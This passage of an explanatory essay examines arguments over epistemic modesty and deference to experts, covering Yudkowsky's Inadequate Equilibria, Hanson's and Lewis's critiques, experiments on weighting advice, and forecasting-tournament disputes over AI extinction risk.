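Economists already knew that inflation had been disappointing when the book came out. Gertler (2017), in *Rethinking the Power of Forward Guidance*, judged in the same month that the policies had had "only very limited success in reflating the economy". Later estimates do find a benefit. Haba, Izawa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Policy Effects since the Introduction of Quantitative and Qualitative Monetary Easing*, used the Bank's own model of the economy to simulate the years from 2013 to mid-2023 without the new policy. They estimated that the policy raised real GDP by 1.3% to 1.8% on average, and annual inflation by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. Japan's GDP is roughly five trillion dollars a year, so the gain would be 65 to 90 billion dollars a year, or 650 to 900 billion over ten years. Yudkowsky had spoken of trillions, although he meant the cost of the earlier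 policy, which had lasted longer.

In December 2024 the Bank published a review of its policies over the previous 25 years. Tsuru (2025), in *The 2% Price Stability Goal Was Too Challenging*, quotes the Bank's admission that the change in people's expectations was "not sufficiently effective to anchor inflation at two percent". Tsuru, who contributed a commentary to the review, thought 1% would have been a better target. Ueda (2024), the Bank's governor, was more positive in *Achievement of the 2 Percent Price Stability Target and Japan's Economy*. He said the easing, along with government spending and recovery abroad, had helped end deflation in the mid-2010s, and that its overall effect so far appeared to be good.

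The Bank was evaluating its own policy, but academic research points in the same direction. In *Survey of the Effects of Unconventional Monetary Policy* (2025), the university economists Aoki and Ueda (a different Ueda) found that many studies report positive effects on output and inflation. For bond purchases large enough to raise commercial banks' deposits at the Bank by 10%, the estimated effect on output ranges from nothing significant to an increase of about 3%. The median effect on inflation is only about 0.1%. Aoki and Ueda also warned that it is extremely hard to separate the effects of monetary policy from those of everything else.

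These estimates suggest that Sumner and Yudkowsky were right that easier money would help Japan, but they don't fit Yudkowsky's picture of a shrinking economy that recovered at once. One could defend him by saying that the Bank still did too little, since it missed its target for years, but then it never tried the policy he wanted, and the events of 2013 can't confirm he was right.

### A house full of light bulbs

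Yudkowsky's wife, Brienne, had severe seasonal affective disorder, a depression that returns every winter. Doctors usually treat it with a light box, a bright lamp that patients sit in front of each day. By 2014 she had tried one for an hour a day without success, but a stay in sunny Chile had helped. Yudkowsky reasoned that she needed more light. He put 65 LED bulbs in the living room and 65 in her bedroom, for about $600. Her symptoms mostly disappeared in the winter of 2015 and partly disappeared the next winter, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights.

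Yudkowsky had found no published study of the idea. A modest person might take this as a sign that it doesn't work, since otherwise some researcher would have tried it. Yudkowsky went ahead because he didn't trust medical research to have tested even an obvious idea. But someone who thought the doctors were probably right could have made the same choice, since at $600 even a small chance of curing a crippling illness was worth paying for.

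The story led to a randomised trial, reported in *100,000 lumens to treat seasonal affective disorder* (Sandkühler, Brochhagen and colleagues, 2021). The researchers took the idea from the book, and Yudkowsky helped them raise money and suggested design ideas. For four weeks, 30 patients spent at least six hours a day, five days a week, in a room at home lit by 40 to 70 very bright bulbs, while the other 32 sat in front of a standard light box for half an hour a day.

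| | Bright room | Light box |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 30 | 32 |
| Average symptom score at the start | 26.3 | 27.9 |
| Average improvement after four weeks | 11.58 | 13.24 |
| 95% confidence interval for the improvement | 8.45 to 14.72 | 9.76 to 16.72 |

Six or seven patients in each group recovered fully. The bright rooms did about as well as the light boxes and let people go about their day, but the trial was too small to detect a moderate difference between the two. It also had no placebo group, so some of the improvement in both groups may have had other causes.

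Sandkühler and colleagues did find some evidence that more light helps. The bulbs gave off far more light than a light box, but they were further from the patients' eyes, so less of it reached them at any moment. Patients whose eyes received more than the median amount improved by 16.7 points, and the rest by 8.9. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison, because the amount of light depended on the patients' rooms and how they hung the bulbs rather than on random assignment. The trial also didn't test Yudkowsky's own prediction. He thought the treatment would work often enough to be worth trying for people with severe cases that had resisted other treatment, though he didn't expect it to work reliably. The trial was not limited to patients for whom light boxes had failed.

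Researchers had given the idea more attention than Yudkowsky's account suggests. Sandkühler and colleagues list four earlier studies that treated the disorder in brightly lit rooms, mostly at clinics and for up to two hours at a time. None had compared such a room with a light box. The team suspected that nobody had tried all-day treatment at home because bright bulbs used to be too expensive. If so, the gap in the research was due more to the price of bulbs than to the bad incentives that Yudkowsky's theory emphasises.

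### Successes without a denominator

A single real success refutes the claim that an amateur can never improve on expert advice, but working out how often amateurs succeed would require counting all the attempts. Yudkowsky called both examples cherry-picked. He also granted that governments will try only those of his proposals that already have prestigious supporters.

A reader who commented on *Inadequacy and Modesty* showed how much this can matter. Suppose you think of 50 policies, the government adopts ten, and eight of them work. You seem to be right 80% of the time, but if 30 of the 50 were plainly bad ideas, at most 20 were good and your true rate is no higher than 40%. Another reader replied that this would still be an excellent result, as long as you let experts talk you out of the bad ideas first. That reply leaves room for both independent thinking and deference, because an outsider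 can propose useful policies even if they can't reliably judge which ones are good.

### The general argument and Rule M

The book's direct case against modesty returns to two points Yudkowsky made in 2006: that perfect Bayesians agree only as a by-product of trying to be accurate, and that a superintelligent AI should not mistake itself for a psychiatric patient.

A newer argument against modesty starts from the rule that a reasoner should use all the evidence he has. If you know that you have studied probability theory and practised avoiding common biases, you should judge how accurate your beliefs are likely to be by looking at people who have done the same, not people in general. Advocates of modesty reply that any crackpot can also point to his special methods. Yudkowsky answered with Flon's Law, a programmers' saying that no language can make it hard to write bad code. He thought that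 a crackpot can likewise misuse any advice about reasoning, so the potential for misuse is no objection to the advice.

Someone suggested to Yudkowsky that we should think of our brains as randomly assigned receivers that give out opinions as signals, so nobody could assume that his own receiver was better than average. Yudkowsky asked why this person didn't believe in God, since most people's receivers signal that God exists. The person answered, "Just no." Yudkowsky replied that if one may say "just no" to most of humanity about God, one may say it to physicists about the interpretation of quantum mechanics. Deferring only to eminent scientists doesn't help either, because a believer can defer to priests in the same way.

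The exchange is effective against Finney's rule of following the average opinion of humanity, at least if the rule has no exceptions. It is less effective against choosing experts by a test that doesn't depend on the answer, such as success at prediction. Yudkowsky used such a test himself when he chose Sumner.

He then stated the principle he thought lay behind modesty, which he called Rule M. It applies to a very general belief X, such as "I have better methods of reasoning than most people", which covers many specific beliefs X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on. One person may hold X because he trusts the Bible, and another because he uses Bayes's rule. If most people who hold any of these beliefs think they are less fallible than the rest, Rule M says you must take the average fallibility of the whole group, F, as your own expected fallibility. You may not consider how fallible the people who share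 your specific belief are.

Yudkowsky tested Rule M on the dreamers from his 2006 post. If a third of the people who believe they are awake are really asleep, then under Rule M you should put the chance that you are awake now at only 67%. Under the same rule, the first superintelligence should conclude that it is a psychiatric patient. He thought both results were absurd, so he rejected the rule.

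The rule's weakness also shows in simple arithmetic. If Fᵢ is the fallibility of people who hold Xᵢ, and each person holds just one of these beliefs, then

F = P(X₁ | X) · F₁ + P(X₂ | X) · F₂ + …

Suppose that 100 people believe they reason unusually well. Ninety of them are wrong about half of all disputed questions, and ten are wrong about a tenth. F is then 46%, which is close to the error rate of the ninety but far above that of the ten. Anyone who can tell which group he belongs to should use that group's rate. But if all 100 are equally sure that they belong to the ten, their confidence is no evidence of which group they are in, and a person with no other evidence should expect to be wrong 46% of the time.

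Rule M gives the right answer when a person has only his own conviction to rely on, but can give a wrong one when he has evidence that the others lack. Yudkowsky formulated the rule himself because he thought its supporters had hardly formalised their view. Those supporters can give up the strict version and still ask whether knowing Bayes's rule moves anyone from the ninety to the ten.

### The dispute with Anna Salamon

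Instead of modesty, Yudkowsky recommended spending more time on the question itself than on who is likely to be right about it. He also advised judging the reliability of one's own brain in the same way as other people's, and correcting the estimate as results come in. This approach once led him to defer to others.

Yudkowsky and a colleague, Anna Salamon, disagreed about how to teach people to ignore sunk costs, meaning money or effort they can no longer recover. He wanted to write a careful script for the leaders of local discussion groups. Salamon wanted to find some volunteers, improvise a lesson and see what happened. He thought they would learn little from watching an improvised lesson fail, since most attempts to correct biases fail anyway. They spent about two months on the script. When an experienced group leader tried it, it failed miserably by Yudkowsky's standards.

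Yudkowsky was used to other people knowing more than he did about particular subjects. This case was different because Salamon had understood his reasons and still disagreed, and he had judged himself more likely to be right. The failure convinced him that he was no better than Salamon at judging which of two people is thinking more clearly. Hanson had told him in 2001 that anyone who prefers his own opinion to someone else's must assume that he is the more meta-rational. Yudkowsky could no longer assume this about Salamon, so he accepted that the conditions of Cowen and Hanson's version of the theorem held between them. Afterwards he hesitated to disagree with her, especially once she had heard him out. He gives similar weight to the opinions of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, after wrongly concluding that Bostrom ought to leave academia.

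One failed script is weak evidence that two people are equally good judges, and nobody ran Salamon's lesson for comparison. But the story shows that deferring to a person can differ from deferring to status. There was no majority to follow, and Yudkowsky thought outsiders would have backed him because he had the more impressive record. He would not defer this way to everyone, and wrote that the world would look extremely different if the average person were like Salamon or Bostrom.

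### Hanson's review

*Why Be Contrarian?* (Hanson, 2017) begins with three things Yudkowsky told readers they could hope to do. Up to twice in a lifetime, they might substantially improve on their civilisation's knowledge after years of work. About once a year, they might combine existing contrarian ideas into something that works better for them personally than the best standard advice. And they could often pick the right side in a dispute between experts. Hanson thought few would object to the first claim. Most of the book concerns the second, but the third matters most often in readers' lives.

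He accepted the second claim and praised the book's account of broken institutions. Official experts try to succeed within their institutions, which can conflict with helping you. For example, drivers can improve on official road signs by using a map, because officials sometimes route traffic to please local residents. Medical advisers recommend treatment too often, and investment advisers too much active trading.

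Hanson did not think this helped with the third claim. Reasonable people could all agree that an institution is broken and that individuals can do better by acting for themselves. Broken institutions therefore don't explain why people disagree, or why a reader of the book should be able to tell which of two disputing experts is right. To do that, the reader would have to be more meta-rational than those experts, not just the general public.

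Yudkowsky had offered some signs of better judgment, such as knowing Bayes's rule, guarding against sunk costs and practising techniques against bias. Hanson agreed that such signs might exist, and that people with poor judgment might overlook them. But he objected that Yudkowsky had given no data showing that these signs work in practice, that some people apply them much more reliably than others, or that the effect is large enough to justify so much disagreement. The experts might also have signs in their favour that Yudkowsky lacked, such as relevant experience.

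In an accompanying essay, Yudkowsky pointed out that in many experiments about 10% of undergraduates don't show the bias under study, and he thought that with practice he could match them. That ambition sounds reasonable, but doing well on laboratory tests is not the same as being right about monetary policy when economists disagree. He admitted that many people who look for contrarian experts end up trusting faith healers.

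Hanson tried to connect the book's two halves himself. He suggested that if high-status experts deny that their institutions are broken, and other people are afraid to contradict them, people willing to be cynical may be right more often. He thought this only partly connected the halves, since Yudkowsky's approach often seems to favour high-status experts over low-status ones. He also noticed that Yudkowsky expected to do better than the world even where he had to work through institutions of his own. Yudkowsky thought the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he had helped to found, could outdo academia at its chosen problems because its private donors freed it from the pressure to publish.

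Hanson guessed that Yudkowsky really believed he and his associates cared more about the truth than other people did. Many sides in many disputes believe this about themselves, and most of them must be wrong. Hanson called *Inadequate Equilibria* "really two disconnected books" and highly recommended the one about institutions.

Hanson made an important concession to people who are trying hard to make a big advance. They need the habit of questioning accepted accounts and thinking arguments through for themselves. If they are much more likely to succeed when they really are more meta-rational than average, it makes sense for them to assume that they are while working on the problem. This partly excuses the scientists whom Yudkowsky had criticised in 2006 for professing modesty while keeping their plans. But it gives no evidence that the assumption is true, so a scientist deciding whether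 to start the project still needs an honest estimate of the odds. Hanson thought that everyone else, and these people on other topics, should keep asking whether they had missed signs that they were less meta-rational than those they disagreed with.

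## Measurements, track records and the later debate over deferring to experts

Gregory Lewis, a doctor then studying catastrophic biological risks, published a long defence of modesty in 2017, at about the time Yudkowsky's book appeared. He argued that you should nearly always base your probability for a claim on the opinions of your epistemic peers and superiors, and give your own conviction no more weight than one peer's. A peer is someone about as well informed as you and about as good at judging the question. In practice, Lewis told readers to find the experts on a question, believe them if they agree, and have little confidence in any answer if they don't.

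### The argument from symmetry

Lewis imagined two peers, Adam and Beatrice, who disagree about whether a tree is an oak. After telling each other everything they have noticed, Adam gives a probability of 0.8 and Beatrice 0.4. An outsider, Oliver, knows only their probabilities and that they are equally good judges. He has no reason to favour either, so he should say 0.6. If they argued about ten thousand trees, Oliver would do better by splitting the difference each time than by leaning toward one of them.

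Adam and Beatrice also know that they are equally good judges, so Lewis thought they should give Oliver's answer. Adam already took the shape of the leaves into account when he arrived at 0.8, so if he moved back toward 0.8 because he finds their shape so convincing, he would be counting it twice.

The midpoint can be wrong when two people have different evidence, as Finney's coins showed. Suppose two people both start at 50%, and independent evidence brings one to 95% and the other to 94.9%. Averaging would make the first person slightly less confident, but combining the evidence would bring both to about 99.7%. Adam and Beatrice avoid this problem because they have shared all their reasons. But Lewis recommended the midpoint even if they could not talk and knew only each other's probabilities, in which case each might have evidence the other lacks.

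Lewis also drew on the arithmetic of measurement. If each person's guess typically misses the truth by σ, and the errors are independent, the average of n guesses typically misses by σ/√n. A hundred people therefore cut the error to a tenth. But people who read the same books tend to make the same mistakes. If any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average is

σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

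With a correlation of 0.25, the error never falls below half of σ, however many people join in.

In *Epistemic modesty* (2017), Richard Ngo, who later took part in the debate about AI risk, found the symmetry argument hard to escape. He worried about where it leads but did not find a solution. If one equally good reasoner can lower your confidence from 80% to 50%, the opinions of billions of people should overwhelm yours, and no rational person could ever defy a consensus. The argument also leads to a regress. Your way of reasoning may be flawed, so you should become less confident. The corrected way may be flawed too, and after enough corrections you believe hardly anything.

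### When peers reject the rule

Philosophers call a similar position the equal weight view, a term Adam Elga used for his own version in 2007. Many philosophers reject it, which creates a problem for anyone who holds it and regards them as peers. In *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, Christensen (2013) imagined a philosopher named Connie who is 99% sure that she should compromise with her peers. She meets Steadman, a peer who is just as sure that people may stand firm, so she compromises and drops to about 50%. She now thinks there is only an even chance that compromising was right. Standing firm would have left her at 99%, so she averages the two answers and moves up to about 75%. That makes her more confident in compromise again, and the next adjustment takes her down to about 62%.

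The adjustments do settle down. If Connie starts out certain, her final confidence c must satisfy

c = c · 0.5 + (1 − c) · 1,

which gives c = 2/3. Christensen still found the reasoning odd, because the more Connie trusts the rule, the more it lowers her confidence in the rule. Elga had raised a more serious objection: a method that sometimes tells people to stop following it gives them contradictory instructions.

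Lewis answered that people should be modest about everything except modesty itself. He admitted that this was inelegant, but pointed out that other theories of belief also have problems when applied to themselves. The exemption keeps the rule consistent, but it lets the rule's supporters hold one belief that most of their peers reject.

### Who counts as a peer

Lewis expected readers to object that experts are often biased. He told them to ask, "How are you better?" Ideology may distort professional economists' views, but it distorts amateurs' views too, and the professionals still know more. If you think you have evidence the experts have missed, you can show it to them. If they change their minds, you were right about its strength, but if they hardly move, you should suspect you overrated it.

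One reader suggested that a disagreement can itself show that someone is not your peer. He thought a theory of vagueness held by many clever philosophers was plainly false, and saw no reason to defer to them. Lewis replied that a crank who thinks he has refuted a basic theorem could use the same reasoning to conclude that all mathematicians are fools. The reader's argument is stronger for obvious truths, because someone who denies that torturing people for fun is wrong gives you a reason to distrust his judgment. But Lewis thought such cases almost never arise between people who seem to be peers.

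Carl Shulman, who had argued for small groups of elite experts in 2006, asked Lewis for his probabilities on several difficult questions. Lewis gave about 10% to the existence of God, 0.5% to the resurrection of Jesus, one in 100,000 to cold fusion and one in a million to extrasensory perception. His answer on God is more consistent than the "Just no" that Yudkowsky heard from his acquaintance. But Lewis reached it by discounting ordinary believers, because they don't form their beliefs independently, and philosophers of religion, because believers are more likely to enter the field. Both adjustments are reasonable, but someone else could make different ones and get a very different number. Lewis conceded that choosing and weighting the experts can start to look like judging the question for yourself.

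### Impressions and double counting

If everyone follows Lewis's rule, people can count the same opinion more than once. Suppose Charlie joins Adam and Beatrice and, like Beatrice, privately thinks 0.4. The three private opinions average 0.53. But if Beatrice has already compromised with Adam and reports 0.6, Charlie will average 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 and get 0.6, which counts Adam's opinion one and a half times and Beatrice's only half a time.

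The remedy is to keep two numbers, an impression and an all-things-considered belief. Your impression is the probability you would give based on your own view of the evidence, while your all-things-considered belief also takes account of what other people think. Readers of Overcoming Bias were already discussing what to call these two numbers in 2008, in response to a post by Hal Finney. If Beatrice reports her impression of 0.4, Charlie can compute the right average, and both can still act on 0.53.

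In larger groups, deferring can do much more damage by slowing the group's learning, even though each person may gain from it. Suppose people guess a cow's weight one after another, and each reports a figure that is 90% the average of the earlier reports and 10% their own observation. After a thousand reports, about half of the first person's error is still in the average. If everyone had reported their own observation, only a thousandth of it would remain.

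The distinction also answers the worry that modest people would never discover anything. Scott Sumner, the economist whose criticism of the Bank of Japan Yudkowsky adopted, keeps these two levels of belief. He argues for his own theory because the profession needs people to argue for their own theories. But he says that if someone made him dictator, he should follow the consensus, since from the outside he sees no objective reason to favour his view over Paul Krugman's. Lewis doubted that everyone could live this way, and suspected that the best researchers may need to be overconfident.

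### What people do with other people's opinions

Lewis's advice matters most if people usually trust themselves too much. Psychologists have tested this by asking people to estimate a quantity, showing them someone else's estimate, and letting them revise their own. The weight a person gives the advice is

w = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Simple averaging gives w = 0.5. In experiments by Ilan Yaniv and others, the typical weight was closer to 0.3. Jack Soll and Richard Larrick found that people often chose one of the two estimates, and that most of their participants would have been more accurate if they had always averaged. In a later review of five kinds of experiment, people gave too little weight to what they could learn from others in 45 studies and too much in four.

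These experiments show that people discount advice, but they don't recreate the conditions of Aumann's theorem. Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012), in *Diverging Opinions*, came closer. They had 48 students, in groups of six, bet on which of two groups an urn belonged to. Each urn had one compartment of red and green balls and another of black and white ones, and a student needed to know about both to identify the urn's group. Every student saw one private draw from the red and green compartment and then 14 public draws. In half of the 24 rounds, the public draws came only from the black and white compartment, so students with different private draws would read the same public evidence in opposite ways.

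After the last draw, the students learned how many bets everyone had placed on each group, and they bet once more. Since they all knew the contents of the possible urns, they had a common prior. If they had also known each other to be rational, they could have learned enough from the betting totals to agree. But students still disagreed in 9 of the 24 games.

Andreoni and Mylovanov estimated how much the earlier bets influenced this last one. The students gave their own earlier bets more than twice the weight of other people's, but a minority accounted for most of this difference. About a fifth of the students had favoured one group after their first draw, even though that draw gave no evidence about which group was right. These students gave their own bets more than ten times the weight of others'. Students who had bet correctly at the start also seemed to favour their own bets, but not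 by a statistically significant amount.

| Weight in the final bet | Own earlier bets | Other people's bets |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 0.039 | 0.015 |
| Students who bet correctly at the start | 0.028 | 0.019 |
| Students who favoured one group at the start | 0.074 | 0.007 |

This fits Hanson's warning that the feeling of being right is a poor guide, since the students who ignored others most were the ones who had made a basic mistake. It also gives Yudkowsky some support, because a student who knew that a fifth of the others were betting irrationally would have had a reason to discount the totals. Even so, following the totals would have been a good strategy, since most of the bets were on the right group in 21 of the 24 games. However, the students could not question each other, and guessing the contents of an urn involves none of the loyalty or pride of a real dispute.

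### Forecasters who argued about AI

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute studied a real dispute by bringing together 80 specialists in various risks and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. It rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. After months of discussion, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

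In 2023 the institute tried again with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, who debated for eight weeks. At the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was about 20%, and the sceptics' was about 0.1%. Both groups had time, incentives and access to each other's reasons, so a lack of discussion cannot explain much of the gap.

The sceptics could point to the superforecasters' record, and the worried group to the specialists' knowledge of AI. Some of the shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. In 2022, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The specialists did better on this question, but both groups had thought the result very unlikely. The specialists' better forecast is also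 weak evidence about extinction, since a person can foresee rapid progress in AI and still expect people to control it.

### One big win

Lewis thought the best defence of immodesty would be a good record of disagreeing with experts. He did not think the rationalist community, which had grown up around Yudkowsky's writings, had one. He credited it with one big success, on AI, and little else. He found the book's successes weak, because Yudkowsky had taken his view of the Bank of Japan from a recognised economist and had tried the light bulbs on only one patient. He compared people with a reputation for being right against the consensus to venture capitalists, who back more winners than chance would predict but still lose most of their bets.

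Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that Yudkowsky and his circle had a very strong track record. He argued that new ideas can take decades to spread between fields, so people who adopt them early from other fields can be right about several questions at once. His main example was the institute's work on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Lewis answered that several academic decision theorists had seen this work, and their reactions ranged from lukewarm to scathing. Bensinger thought the theorists might be slow to appreciate it, while Lewis thought it more likely that the rationalists had pursued an unproductive approach. Each could judge the question only by relying on the experts or on his own assessment of the theory.

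Shulman took a position between them. He thought Yudkowsky had had some striking successes but overestimated how often institutions are broken. He approved of Yudkowsky's confidence in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, because physicists publish their arguments about it and an outsider can check whether they know something he doesn't. Shulman had seen no such checking behind Yudkowsky's views on nutrition. Requiring this check is stricter than relying on a general theory of institutional failure, because the outsider has to find out why the experts disagree with him.

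### Whether to defer to Yudkowsky

By 2022 some people were deferring to Yudkowsky himself. He had begun saying publicly that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, and the researcher Ben Garfinkel saw newcomers to the field taking this on trust. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel argued that they should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of anyone else who was smart and had thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel's own estimate of the risk this century was in the low to middle single digits, in percent.

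Garfinkel listed predictions that he thought showed Yudkowsky had a habit of dramatic overconfidence. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he expected that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would exist by 2010. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In the 2008 debate with Hanson, he pictured a few programmers making the decisive breakthrough without much computing power. Garfinkel thought the next decade supported Hanson's side more, because progress depended on huge amounts of computing power and data. But he noted that Hanson had praised Cyc, an AI project that now looks like a dead end.

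Garfinkel acknowledged that he had cherry-picked these examples and that a full survey would look better for Yudkowsky. The examples can show that Yudkowsky has made serious mistakes, but not how often he makes them compared with other people. In later reflections on the post, Garfinkel agreed that he had not done enough to support his conclusion about how far to defer. He still thought the 1999 prediction was relevant because it closely resembled Yudkowsky's current one.

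Ngo strongly disagreed with the post. He thought people who make no bold claims have clean records because they have contributed few new ideas, and that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He would defer more to the general direction of Yudkowsky's views than to almost anyone else's, while correcting for overconfidence. He also objected that scoring people this way favours those who publish all-things-considered beliefs over those who publish impressions. If everyone defers to the cautious people, who are themselves deferring to others, original thinkers lose influence.

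Garfinkel replied that originality is different from reliability. The first person to take a theory seriously may be attached to it, or may have believed it before the evidence justified it. To separate Yudkowsky's influence from his accuracy, Garfinkel imagined that Yudkowsky had never published anything and a freak magnetic storm had put the same ideas into people's heads. Yudkowsky would then have had no effect on the world, but there would be just as much reason to trust his estimates.

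Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the exact probabilities mattered more than Ngo allowed. For example, a donation to prevent an engineered pandemic from ending humanity is wasted if AI kills everyone anyway. A 50% chance of that halves the donation's expected value, but a 99.99% chance, which Shah took to be roughly Yudkowsky's figure, reduces it to a ten-thousandth.

Ngo answered that nobody was proposing to adopt Yudkowsky's figures whole. Suppose that Yudkowsky gives the claims behind his research a 90% chance of being right and Ngo gives them 10%. If you halve Yudkowsky's figure to allow for overconfidence, and give the result 30% of the weight, you get

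0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205.

The research then looks about twice as promising as Ngo thinks it is, not nine times. The same method reduces the gap in Shah's example. A donor who gives 30% of the weight to Yudkowsky's 99.99% and the rest to 50% would value the pandemic work at 35% of its full worth, compared with 50% if they ignored Yudkowsky. Shah's enormous differences therefore matter mainly to people who defer to one person almost completely, which is the group Garfinkel was worried about.

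### Advice for newcomers

Newcomers to AI safety can rarely judge the arguments well at first, and Garfinkel thought it reasonable for them to start by deferring to people who had studied them. But the experts disagree, and many of them have influenced each other. Ten people who give the same estimate may all have taken it from one person, so it helps to ask each of them for their own impression and the reasons behind it.

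It also helps to find out how a group came to hold an unusual belief. Suppose a group now gives a claim a probability of 50%. If its members started at 10% and moved after a year of research, they found evidence that multiplied the odds by nine. A newcomer who trusts the research and also starts at 10% should join them at 50%, and one who starts at 50% should go to 90%. If the members already gave the claim 50% when they joined, and have learned nothing since, their agreement adds no evidence. The newcomer should ask the same about the sceptics, because experts who studied the research and were not persuaded provide evidence against the claim.
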